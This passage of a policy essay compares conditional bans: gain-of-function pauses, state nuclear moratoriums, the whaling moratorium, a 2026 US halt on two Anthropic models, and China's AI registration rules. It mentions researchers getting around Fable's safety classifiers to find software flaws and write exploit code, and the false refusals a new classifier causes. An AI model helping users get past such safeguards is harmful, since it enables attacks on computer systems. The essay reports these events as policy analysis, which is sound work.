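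A pause can last longer for the researchers it affects than it does officially, as it did for the two influenza projects that NIH eventually approved. Both had passed scientific review in 2013. NIH moved their money to other work during the pause and did not release funds for the original experiments until 2019, more than a year after the pause officially ended. NIH's support for one project ended in August 2020, so its researchers waited more than four years for at most 20 months of funded work.

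It is hard to say whether the delay did much harm. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist, told CIDRAP in 2017 that nobody knew whether the stalled experiments would have moved the field forward, but that his colleagues had spent a lot of time waiting and justifying their work. Some researchers found other methods. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the disputed H5N1 studies, said his team had been using a system without live virus to study how bird flu adapts to mammals, and would now propose the experiments it couldn't do during the pause. If safer methods can answer most of the important questions, a pause does fairly little harm and may even encourage scientists to develop those methods.

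The American Society for Microbiology argues that the 2026 policy defines its prohibited categories so broadly that shutting down the research in them would impede the country's response to infectious diseases. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, would rather invest in training and safer laboratories. Safer laboratories would make accidents rarer but would not stop anyone from misusing published results.

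All the federal halts have been enforced through research funding, as the recombinant DNA guidelines were in the 1970s. The United States has no general law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service. A separate federal program controls who may possess, use and transfer listed pathogens and toxins, but otherwise federal rules mostly don't cover privately funded research. Under the 2026 policy, institutions that receive federal money are asked to identify and report dangerous work paid for by others, but the policy bans only federal funding of such work. Institutions without federal money are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though ignoring them could count against a later application for federal funds.

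According to the policy, stopping all dangerous research in the United States would take a new law. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would create a board within the executive branch to review proposed federal funding for high-risk research. Because the bill is about federal funding, it would still leave most private work uncovered.

Purely computational research is mostly exempt too. Unless a prohibited foreign partner is involved, a scientist may use software to design a new form of a pathogen, and the restrictions apply only once a proposal includes making it. The exemption keeps much harmless modeling free of restrictions, but a dangerous design could exist, and leak, before anyone has to apply for a review. OSTP is to convene a group to monitor developments that combine biology and AI.

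American rules have even less influence abroad. The new policy bars federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", and lets agencies fund research in other countries only after checking that the local institution can oversee it adequately. This keeps American money out of poorly supervised laboratories, but a foreign scientist who loses an American grant can look for money elsewhere and would no longer have to report to NIH. The voluntary halt of 2012 was formally weaker, since nobody could enforce it, but it included researchers in several countries from the start.

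## Long-lasting conditional bans on nuclear power and whaling

The halts on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research mostly gave way to some form of review, but other conditional bans have lasted for decades. California's ban on new nuclear plants is fifty years old, and the international ban on commercial whaling has been in force for forty. Both bear on the fourth disputed point, whether an unmet condition makes a ban permanent. Nobody has met California's condition. The whaling ban has stayed in force even though scientists did most of the work it required.

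### California's waste condition

Spent reactor fuel remains radioactive for thousands of years. American utilities expected to send it away for reprocessing, so they built only small storage pools at their reactors. After the government shelved reprocessing in the 1970s, the pools began to fill.

In June 1976 Californians voted on Proposition 15, which would have barred new nuclear plants unless someone developed a permanent way to dispose of the waste. The legislature passed a milder law just before the vote. Tarlock (1983) writes in *California Need Not Go Nuclear* that this law was meant to blunt the initiative's appeal and to make the federal government prove that waste disposal was safe. Voters rejected the initiative, and the milder law took effect.

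Under the main provision, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* (2019), the California Energy Commission must find that a demonstrated means of permanent disposal exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. Either house of the legislature then has 100 legislative days to reject the finding by majority vote, and it must give reasons. If the Commission reconsiders and reaches the same finding, only a new statute can overturn it.

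People often describe California's law as stricter than it is. For example, Penn (2026) writes in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* that the law bars new plants until the federal government finds a place to store spent fuel permanently. The statute requires an approved and demonstrated disposal method, but a disposal site doesn't have to be available yet. The Commission must also keep accepting and processing applications for new plants, although it can't grant any until the condition is met.

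In January 1978 the Commission reported that it could not yet make the finding, and three utilities asked it to reconsider. The Commission refused because its report was only advice to the legislature, but it offered to consider petitions for a hearing that contained significant new evidence (Ryan, 1978, *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition*). It also listed federal standards and studies, due over the next few years, that might change its conclusion.

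California's utilities could not produce this evidence themselves. It had to come from the federal government, whose disposal program stalled for reasons the utilities could do very little about. Federal law required the government to start taking spent fuel by 1998. It chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the disposal site in 2002, but Congress withdrew the money in 2011 after years of opposition from the state, according to *Understanding Nuclear Moratoriums* by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association.

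### The 1983 Supreme Court decision

Two of the utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978. They argued that federal law leaves nuclear safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had decided in 1977 that it could keep licensing reactors without a disposal method. A trial court agreed, but an appeals court reversed the decision.

In 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban. It agreed with the utilities that a state may not stop nuclear construction on safety grounds. But states decide whether they need a power plant and can afford it, and California said its concern was economic. Without a disposal method, nobody could estimate the cost of nuclear power, and reactors might have to shut down when their pools were full. The appeals court had concluded that California was concerned ["not with the adequacy of the method, but rather with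 its existence"](#).

Tarlock thought the result was right but called the economic purpose a fiction, because the cost of nuclear waste depends largely on how dangerous it is. The Court declined to look for the legislature's true motive, partly because California could have stopped new plants anyway by refusing each one a certificate on economic grounds.

That remark supports the equivalence view, since a state determined to block reactors can do it with a ban or a series of refusals. But the same opinion contains evidence against that view. The utilities had said they would not build in California unless the courts struck down most of its ordinary certification rules as well as the moratorium. In a footnote, the Supreme Court called it unreasonable to presume that a duty to provide information would discourage construction as much as a moratorium. A plant took 12 to 14 years to plan and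 build, and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million on one project before filing its first notice. A company might risk that much on an uncertain application, but it would hardly do so if the state was forbidden to approve the plant.

The ruling also meant that a state would have lost in court if it admitted to banning reactors because they were unsafe, so California's official reason for its ban doesn't reliably show why people supported it.

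### A problem solved another way

The economic danger the Court described mostly went away without a disposal method. Utilities packed more fuel into their pools and later moved older fuel into dry casks, which are large steel and concrete containers beside the reactor. Storage still costs money, and opponents of nuclear power point out that nobody knows the final cost, but full pools have not forced widespread shutdowns.

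Under California's law, the Commission can't take this into account, because the law's condition specifies one remedy, permanent disposal, instead of the harm the remedy was meant to prevent. If the legislature had asked whether a new plant could store its fuel reliably for as long as necessary, the Commission might well have been able to answer yes decades ago.

The ban also discouraged the state from studying new nuclear plants. In 2021, state agencies left them out of their models of a carbon-free grid because of the ban, according to the sponsor's statement in the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026). This is a mild version of Dean Ball's objection to a ban on superintelligence. The law allowed the agencies to model new plants, but they saw little point in doing so while nobody could build them.

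The 2026 law lets agencies evaluate nuclear power despite what it calls the ["conditional prohibitions"](#) on new plants. It also orders a study by January 1, 2028, which must recommend changes to the ban, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026). The text refers to reactors that the state may permit after amending the ban, so legislators seem to expect to rewrite the condition rather than wait for someone to meet it. The Assembly approved the final version 71 to 1. A bill to amend the ban directly had failed in February, according to LegiScan's *CA AB305*.

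Most of the argument is no longer about waste. Penn reports that lawmakers are now much less worried about it than about meeting the state's clean energy goals. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026), the sponsor, Lisa Calderon, said that California's choice fifty years ago reflected "the technologies and needs of that era". She mentioned climate and electricity prices but not waste. Opponents still raise waste, accidents and the high cost of new reactors.

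### How other states' bans ended

Rhode Island restricted new nuclear plants in 1974, two years before California, and at least twelve other states followed. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) sorts these laws into four types: outright bans, bans that last until there is a permanent federal waste site, laws that require approval by the legislature, and laws that require approval by voters. The table covers the states that have lifted or loosened their restrictions in the past decade and the main ones that have not.

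| State | What a new plant needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | A federal waste site and a benefit to customers | Repealed in 2016 |
| Kentucky | A means of permanent waste disposal | Repealed in 2017 |
| Montana | Approval by voters | Repealed in 2021 |
| West Virginia | A working national waste site | Repealed in 2022 |
| Connecticut | A federally approved disposal method | Partly lifted in 2025, for towns that vote to host an advanced reactor |
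| Illinois | A federally approved disposal method | Lifted for small reactors, then fully repealed by early 2026 |
| New Jersey | A federally approved disposal method | Replaced in April 2026 with a condition about storage |
| California | A federally approved disposal method | In force |
| Oregon | A federal waste site and a statewide vote | In force |
| Massachusetts | Several conditions, including a statewide vote | In force, with a repeal bill pending in 2026 |
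| Rhode Island and Vermont | Approval by the legislature | In force |
| Minnesota | Nothing would suffice | In force |

None of these bans ended because someone met its condition. The federal government still has no permanent site for spent fuel, so the states that wanted reactors changed their laws. Seven did so between 2016 and 2026, when waste disposal had barely improved but demand for electricity was rising and many states wanted to cut carbon emissions. This is strong evidence that politics and demand determined when the bans ended.

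Illinois Governor J. B. Pritzker vetoed a repeal of the state's nuclear ban in 2023, then agreed later that year to allow reactors of up to 300 megawatts from 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *US States Continue to Generate Nuclear Legislation* (2025). By August 2025 he supported a full repeal.

New Jersey's new law comes closest of these to turning a ban into a license. The old law required a federally approved waste disposal method that did not exist. The new law still sets a condition on waste, but one that a company can meet. The state's environmental commissioner can approve a plant that stores its waste safely and in line with federal rules (*New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium*, Nuclear News, 2026).

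Minnesota law forbids regulators to approve a new nuclear plant. The US Department of Energy correctly calls this an outright ban, while NEI's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101* links it to the lack of a federal waste site. Waste was a reason for passing the law, but opening a waste site would not end the ban.

Repealing a ban does not guarantee new reactors. Wisconsin had no new reactor ten years after lifting its ban. Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate an agreement to close California's last nuclear plant, says that no utility or independent power producer in the state has had "the slightest interest" in building more at current costs, according to Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026). If he is right, California's ban has had little effect for much of its life, which would help explain why it lasted, since companies do not spend much on lobbying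 for permission they wouldn't use.

### Decades of licensing without new permits

The federal government never banned reactors, and any company could apply to the NRC for a license. But the NRC did not authorize construction of any new commercial reactors between 1978 and 2012. The licensing record for those 34 years looks much like what a nationwide version of California's ban would have produced.

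The main reason is that almost nobody applied. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, and utilities ordered reactors expecting that growth to continue. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth fell to less than half that rate, and rising interest rates made a plant that took ten years to build very expensive to finance. Utilities canceled about a hundred reactors. They had already stopped ordering new ones before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, so the accident and the stricter rules that followed cannot have started the decline.

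Events after applications resumed in 2007 also point to cost. The NRC licensed fourteen large reactors, but companies have finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Those two cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. In South Carolina, the owners of two other licensed reactors abandoned construction in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

The NRC was still partly responsible for the high costs. After Three Mile Island it changed its requirements for reactors that companies were already building, and tearing out finished work is slow and expensive. Some companies surely didn't apply because they expected a long and unpredictable review. Cost and regulation therefore can't be separated completely, but falling demand and expensive construction would probably have stopped most new plants even under a much more lenient agency.

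In 2012 the NRC also stopped issuing final reactor licenses, after a federal appeals court ruled that it had not properly examined what would happen if the country never opened a permanent site for nuclear waste. The agency studied the question and concluded in 2014 that companies could store spent fuel safely for as long as necessary, and licensing resumed. The NRC could do the study itself and had applicants waiting, and it finished in two years, while California has waited fifty for an answer to a similar problem. A critic could fairly object that an agency whose job is licensing reactors was always likely to find that licensing could continue.

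### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) is a body of governments that sets catch limits under a 1946 treaty. It let whalers take too many whales for decades, and several species nearly disappeared. In 1982 its members voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Indigenous communities could still hunt under separate limits. The IWC also committed to assess whale populations by 1990 and consider setting commercial limits above zero.

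This was only a promise to consider changing the catch limits, so no finding about whale numbers would end the moratorium automatically. The treaty requires three-quarters of the votes cast to change a catch limit. The moratorium itself had passed by 25 votes to 7, one more vote than it needed.

The old rules had failed partly because they required facts that nobody knew, such as how fast a whale population could grow. The IWC's scientific committee therefore designed a procedure that uses only past catches and estimates of current numbers, with their margins of error. It sets the catch to zero if a population appears to be below 54% of its original size, and reduces the catch when the estimates are poor. The committee tested the procedure on simulated whale populations over a hundred years, including cases where the counts were biased or the environment got worse.

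The committee recommended the procedure, but in 1993 the IWC declined to adopt it. Philip Hammond, the committee's chairman, resigned in protest. The IWC accepted the procedure in 1994 but would not use it until members agreed on a system of inspection and supervision. At the same meeting it created a sanctuary in the Southern Ocean, where commercial whaling would remain illegal even if the moratorium ended.

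Supervision made sense because a safe catch limit doesn't protect whales if whalers ignore it, and Soviet whalers had secretly killed far more whales than they reported. But the negotiations dragged on over who would pay for observers, whether to track whale meat by its DNA and whether an agreement would end the moratorium. They broke down in 2006.

Some members also had objections that better supervision would not have resolved. Australia had opposed all commercial whaling since 1979, and other governments considered it cruel or unnecessary however many whales there were. No scientific result could have satisfied them. Whaling countries had some reason to feel cheated, since they were asked to meet a condition that many other members did not think mattered. Opponents could reply that the treaty allowed them to vote as they liked, and that the 1982 decision had promised only a review.

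The voting rule also helped keep the moratorium in place, because imposing or lifting one took three-quarters of the votes. In 2006 a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary passed by 33 votes to 32, but lifting it would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. In 2018 Japan's proposal to allow some commercial whaling lost by 41 to 27. Those 41 votes were only about 60% of the total, so the moratorium's supporters couldn't have imposed one if it hadn't already existed.

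The three main whaling countries avoided the ban in different ways. Norway objected within the treaty's deadline, so the moratorium never bound it. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and sets its own limits, using a version of the scientists' procedure that it adjusted to allow larger catches. Iceland did not object in time. It left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation against the moratorium. Several members refused to recognize the reservation, but Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

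Japan objected at first but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It then killed hundreds of whales in most years under an exemption that let each government issue its own permits for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic program was not for scientific research. Japan left the IWC in 2019 and now hunts whales commercially in its own waters.

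The moratorium has therefore lasted partly because the countries that most wanted to end it could leave or ignore it. It still reduced whaling greatly, and many whale populations have grown since. A government that opposes whaling on principle would call that a success, although the IWC no longer controls the whaling that continues.

### What keeps a ban in place

A right to ask for a review helps much less than the recombinant DNA case suggests. At NIH, scientists who asked for a change could also do the experiments that might justify it. California's utilities could petition the Energy Commission, but they could not build a national waste site. Whaling countries could raise the moratorium at every IWC meeting, and whaling scientists could supply the evidence, but nobody had a duty to act on it.

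Who would gain from ending the ban matters more. Many biologists wanted the NIH rules loosened, and biologists dominated the committee that advised on them. Whaling, by contrast, was a small industry in a few countries. Most IWC members had no whalers, and some had voters who cared a great deal about whales. Nuclear bans were stable while few companies wanted to build plants, and began to fall when states wanted more low-carbon power. On this evidence, a ban on a technology that many rich companies want badly would come under pressure long before anyone met its condition.

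A ban's stated condition matters if meeting it would resolve supporters' real objection. One way to find out is to ask them, before the ban passes, whether they would vote to lift it if the condition were met tomorrow. Australia would have said no when the whaling moratorium was adopted in 1982. The 2025 statement on superintelligence is similarly ambiguous, because both people who want only a delay and people who think the technology should never exist can sign it.

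The rule for lifting a ban can matter more than all of this. American states ended their nuclear bans by ordinary legislation, so a change in public opinion was enough. At the IWC, a minority of just over a quarter can keep the moratorium indefinitely. California's law partly ensures that the ban ends once its condition is met. A single house of the legislature can send the Commission's first finding back, but only a new statute can overturn the second, so legislators who disliked nuclear power for other reasons could not keep the ban by doing nothing.

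## Government permission for AI releases in the United States and China

The bans on nuclear plants and whaling have lasted for decades, but governments have acted much faster on AI releases. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced two of the most capable AI models off the market and let them return within three weeks. China has required permission for many public AI services since 2023 and has granted it hundreds of times. Both cases are relevant to the fifth disputed point, how governments use such powers over AI.

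### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after the newest models had become very good at finding software flaws. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

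A developer can ask officials whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with officials. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

All of this is voluntary. Another clause bars anyone from reading the section on frontier models as authorizing a mandatory license for developing or releasing AI. This stops officials from using the order as the legal basis for a license, but it doesn't stop them from relying on another law, and the order elsewhere leaves agencies' existing powers intact.

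The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration showed how it might respond to a company that declined a request.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards, including *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organizations to help them defend computer systems.

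Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. In *Scoop* (2026), an administration official told Axios that officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, requiring it to get an export license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the deadline for compliance at roughly 90 minutes.

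Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company called the order a misunderstanding and complained that Lutnick had given no specific details of the danger.

Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos without a license, as reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter did not mention Fable. Mythos therefore came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards. This order is understandable because officials could check the organizations on a list, which they could not do with the general public.

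Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, and the government could do so without a new law. The June 12 order covered only two models, but to end it Anthropic accepted duties that also apply to models it had not yet released.

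### A license in form, a ban in effect

The six features used earlier to describe bans and licenses show how far the order's form was from its effect.

| Feature | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the order forbade | Giving foreign nationals access to two models | Nearly all use of both models |
| Who could start a review | Anthropic, by applying for a license | Officials and Anthropic's executives, in private talks |
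| What someone had to show | No stated test | Safeguards and promises that satisfied Lutnick |
| Who decided | Commerce, with other departments reviewing applications | Lutnick |
| Class-wide or case-by-case | One company's two models | The same, with an exemption for listed users |
| Default outcome | The license requirement continued "until further notice" | Both models stayed offline |

Both models returned because Lutnick lifted the license requirement, first for some users and then altogether, not because Commerce granted a license. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026), an entry in a database of new policies, classifies the letter that imposed the requirement as an "export ban". Lawyers call the letter a license requirement, and both are accurate descriptions of a conditional ban.

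The government did not publish a condition for ending the ban, and officials gave different accounts of what would end it. The official who spoke to Axios in June said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could do little to satisfy that condition. Fortune (2026) reported that officials privately told the company the limits would end once the government's security concerns were addressed. On June 30, Lutnick relied on Anthropic's promises.

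California's nuclear ban also depended on things companies could not do themselves, but it has lasted fifty years. Lutnick could end the AI ban alone, by letter, and both sides wanted to settle. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the government also had reason to worry that a long ban would shake confidence in the American AI industry. The case fits the pattern in the nuclear and whaling bans, in which the people who would gain from ending a ban mattered more than its stated condition.

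Imposing the ban was also easier than getting a license under it would have been. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau at Commerce, told Congress that such a letter needs no formal approval from other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce can therefore stop a model on its own, but the State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications for a license to let it continue. This arrangement reduces false approvals but increases false refusals.

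### Doubts about the legal basis

Export control law gives the US government power over goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach foreigners. The Commerce Department had never before applied it to the use of an AI model. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing law did not cover it.

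Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick justified the order by citing a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia. But the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

The government's strongest legal argument concerns the model's weights, but ordinary users never receive the weights, only answers to their questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that a rival could ask a model enormous numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because export rules already let companies release software that experts could laboriously reverse-engineer.

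Rozenshtein was more generous and thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. No court had ruled on the question when the controls ended. A customer with employees in Canada had sued on June 23, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which may have left little for a judge to decide. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of the House had also asked Commerce for its legal authority, factual basis and technical evaluation. A licensing statute would have settled the question of legal authority in advance.

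### How dangerous the bypass was

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the Amazon researchers had found little. They had used Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

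If this finding is right, it matters a great deal, because officials weighing the harm $H$ against the benefit $B$ should count only the harm that a refusal would prevent. Removing Fable barely hinders an attacker who can get the same help from a model already on sale, so $H$ is close to zero, while millions of people lose a useful product.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a more serious account of the bypass. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that it made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the milder account, and it ran the comparison itself. But it also says that Mythos is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the best human experts. Fable is the same model with safeguards, so an official who had just learned of a way around them had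 reason to ask what else might get through.

That is a fair argument for a halt of a few days, but a weaker one for a halt of eighteen. Anthropic had reported on the first day that other models could do the same, and government testers could have checked that claim quickly.

Anthropic trained a new classifier during the halt and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The figure covers only that one technique, and it would give poor protection if the remaining cases were dangerous. Suppose that 1% of attempts got through and that attempts were independent. Someone who tried a hundred times would then succeed at least once with probability

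$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Anthropic answers that the few responses that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, so their content matters more than the percentage. The new classifier is an improvement, but it also produces more false refusals on a small scale, blocking harmless requests from people writing and fixing ordinary software.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of Commerce that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. If Anthropic has described CAISI's view of the old safeguards correctly, it is hard to see what evaluation supported taking Fable away from everyone. CAISI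 might have reached that view only after June 12, or other officials might have judged the risk differently, but outsiders can't tell without a public assessment.

Anthropic also objected that no company could release a new model if any narrow bypass justified a recall, because no known safeguard stops every bypass. This is correct, and a ban that lasted until a model was impossible to misuse would be permanent. The government instead accepted a repair and promises of cooperation, which is closer to how a regulator treats a licensed factory that has had an accident.

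### The release of GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. This was a request, whereas Anthropic had received an order. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), it was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

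OpenAI complied, and on June 26 it opened the model to a small group of organizations and told the government who they were. Officials approved customers case by case under unclear criteria, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026), the company said it had agreed because this seemed the fastest way to a general release, but that such a process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people defending computer systems and others.

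CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and the model went on general release two days later. A White House official disputed that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

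This was legally correct, because no statute prohibited the release of GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had just watched the government shut down its main rival's best models after that rival declined to pause. Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in July, when he told Congress that any company tempted to skip the order's voluntary path now knows his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models.

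Developers may therefore release a model until the government prohibits it, but they have a strong incentive to ask first. Cooperation saved OpenAI little time. Its limited release lasted thirteen days, while the controls on Anthropic lasted eighteen, but OpenAI never had to withdraw a product from people already using it.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

The executive order gave officials until August 1 to write a permanent version of the voluntary process. An official confirmed on August 3 that this version was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the administration briefed a few invited companies and told them it would not publish the document. Some in the industry feared other companies would stay out because they did not know what they would be joining, Semafor reported.

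The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had been allowed to see it, or whether a participating company could still share its models with foreign governments. The Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety had also stalled by then, so there was no sign of a statute that might replace the framework soon.

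There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to do well on them, and details of the hacking tests might help attackers. But these reasons don't justify hiding the rules on who must take the tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified and publishing a threshold, such as an amount of computing power, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

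Secrecy also makes the system impossible to evaluate. OpenAI cited its own safety concerns when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and there is no public evidence that officials were involved. But if officials asked a company to delay a model under the framework, the public might see the same announcement.

### Voluntary review or licensing in disguise

Critics with very different politics have reached the same conclusion. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that a series of steps together created a license, though none did so alone. The libertarian Cato Institute calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, July 2026), published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, complains of "ad hoc, deal-by-deal reactions"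 without a clear standard or a predictable process.

The Center for American Progress, Cato and Anthropic disagree about the remedy. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Cato dislikes advance approval of any kind but still prefers the FDA's version, because the FDA must tie its decisions to specific risks, give reasons and allow appeals. Anthropic supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases, but said the June order lacked the transparency, fairness and clarity that such a process needs.

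The administration argues that it acted quickly and kept regulation light. Commerce's spokesman said in June that the department had needed only two weeks to protect national security and let Mythos return to some users. Kessler told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Speed is an advantage, since a conventional licensing agency might have taken months to reach either decision. But the government moved quickly by leaving out published criteria and outside scrutiny, which also make mistakes and favoritism easier to detect.

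The evidence of favoritism is mixed. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. This suggests that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. On the other hand, the government restricted OpenAI's new model two weeks later and lifted the controls on Anthropic as soon as the two sides reached a deal. The simplest reading is that officials were worried about hacking and were harder on a company they disliked, but published criteria would have made this much easier to check.

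The Center for American Progress also describes a hypothetical case in which officials let one political party use a powerful model before an election and secretly deny it to the other. Nothing suggests this has happened, but a secret list of trusted partners would make it hard to discover.

### China's registration system

China's controls are older and much more routine than those in the United States. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They require any service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, a company cannot open a covered service to the public until the CAC accepts its filing, so the registration works as a license, although its Chinese name, *bei'an*, means putting something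 on file. The United States describes its own version of licensing as voluntary.

The developer first tests its model against a technical standard and writes a report. It sends the report to the CAC's provincial office with its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials check the documents and test the model themselves, and the national office makes the final decision. A company that builds a product on someone else's registered model usually needs only a simpler local registration.

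The standard, which a government committee issued in February 2024, lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other forbidden content, under the heading "core socialist values". Most of the rest concern discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights, such as privacy. A national standard with similar requirements followed in 2025. The 2024 version sets these pass marks.

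| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last pass mark is a sensible precaution, because without it a developer could satisfy the censors by making its model refuse every question about politics or history. The standard therefore limits both banned content and needless refusals, at least in individual answers.

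These thresholds can work because a single bad answer usually does little damage. A model can pass even if one in ten of its answers to the risk questions is unacceptable. That may be tolerable for insults or false advertising, but a model that gave usable instructions for a biological weapon one time in ten would be extremely dangerous. The Chinese standard shows that a government can write a numerical test for AI and apply it to hundreds of services, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone can write one for catastrophic risks.

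Baidu, one of the first companies to get through the process, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on August 31, 2023. The CAC reported that 302 services had registered by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. So the system did not become the ban on language models that some people had expected from the April 2023 draft. The final version replaced the draft's requirement that all generated content be true and accurate with a duty to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

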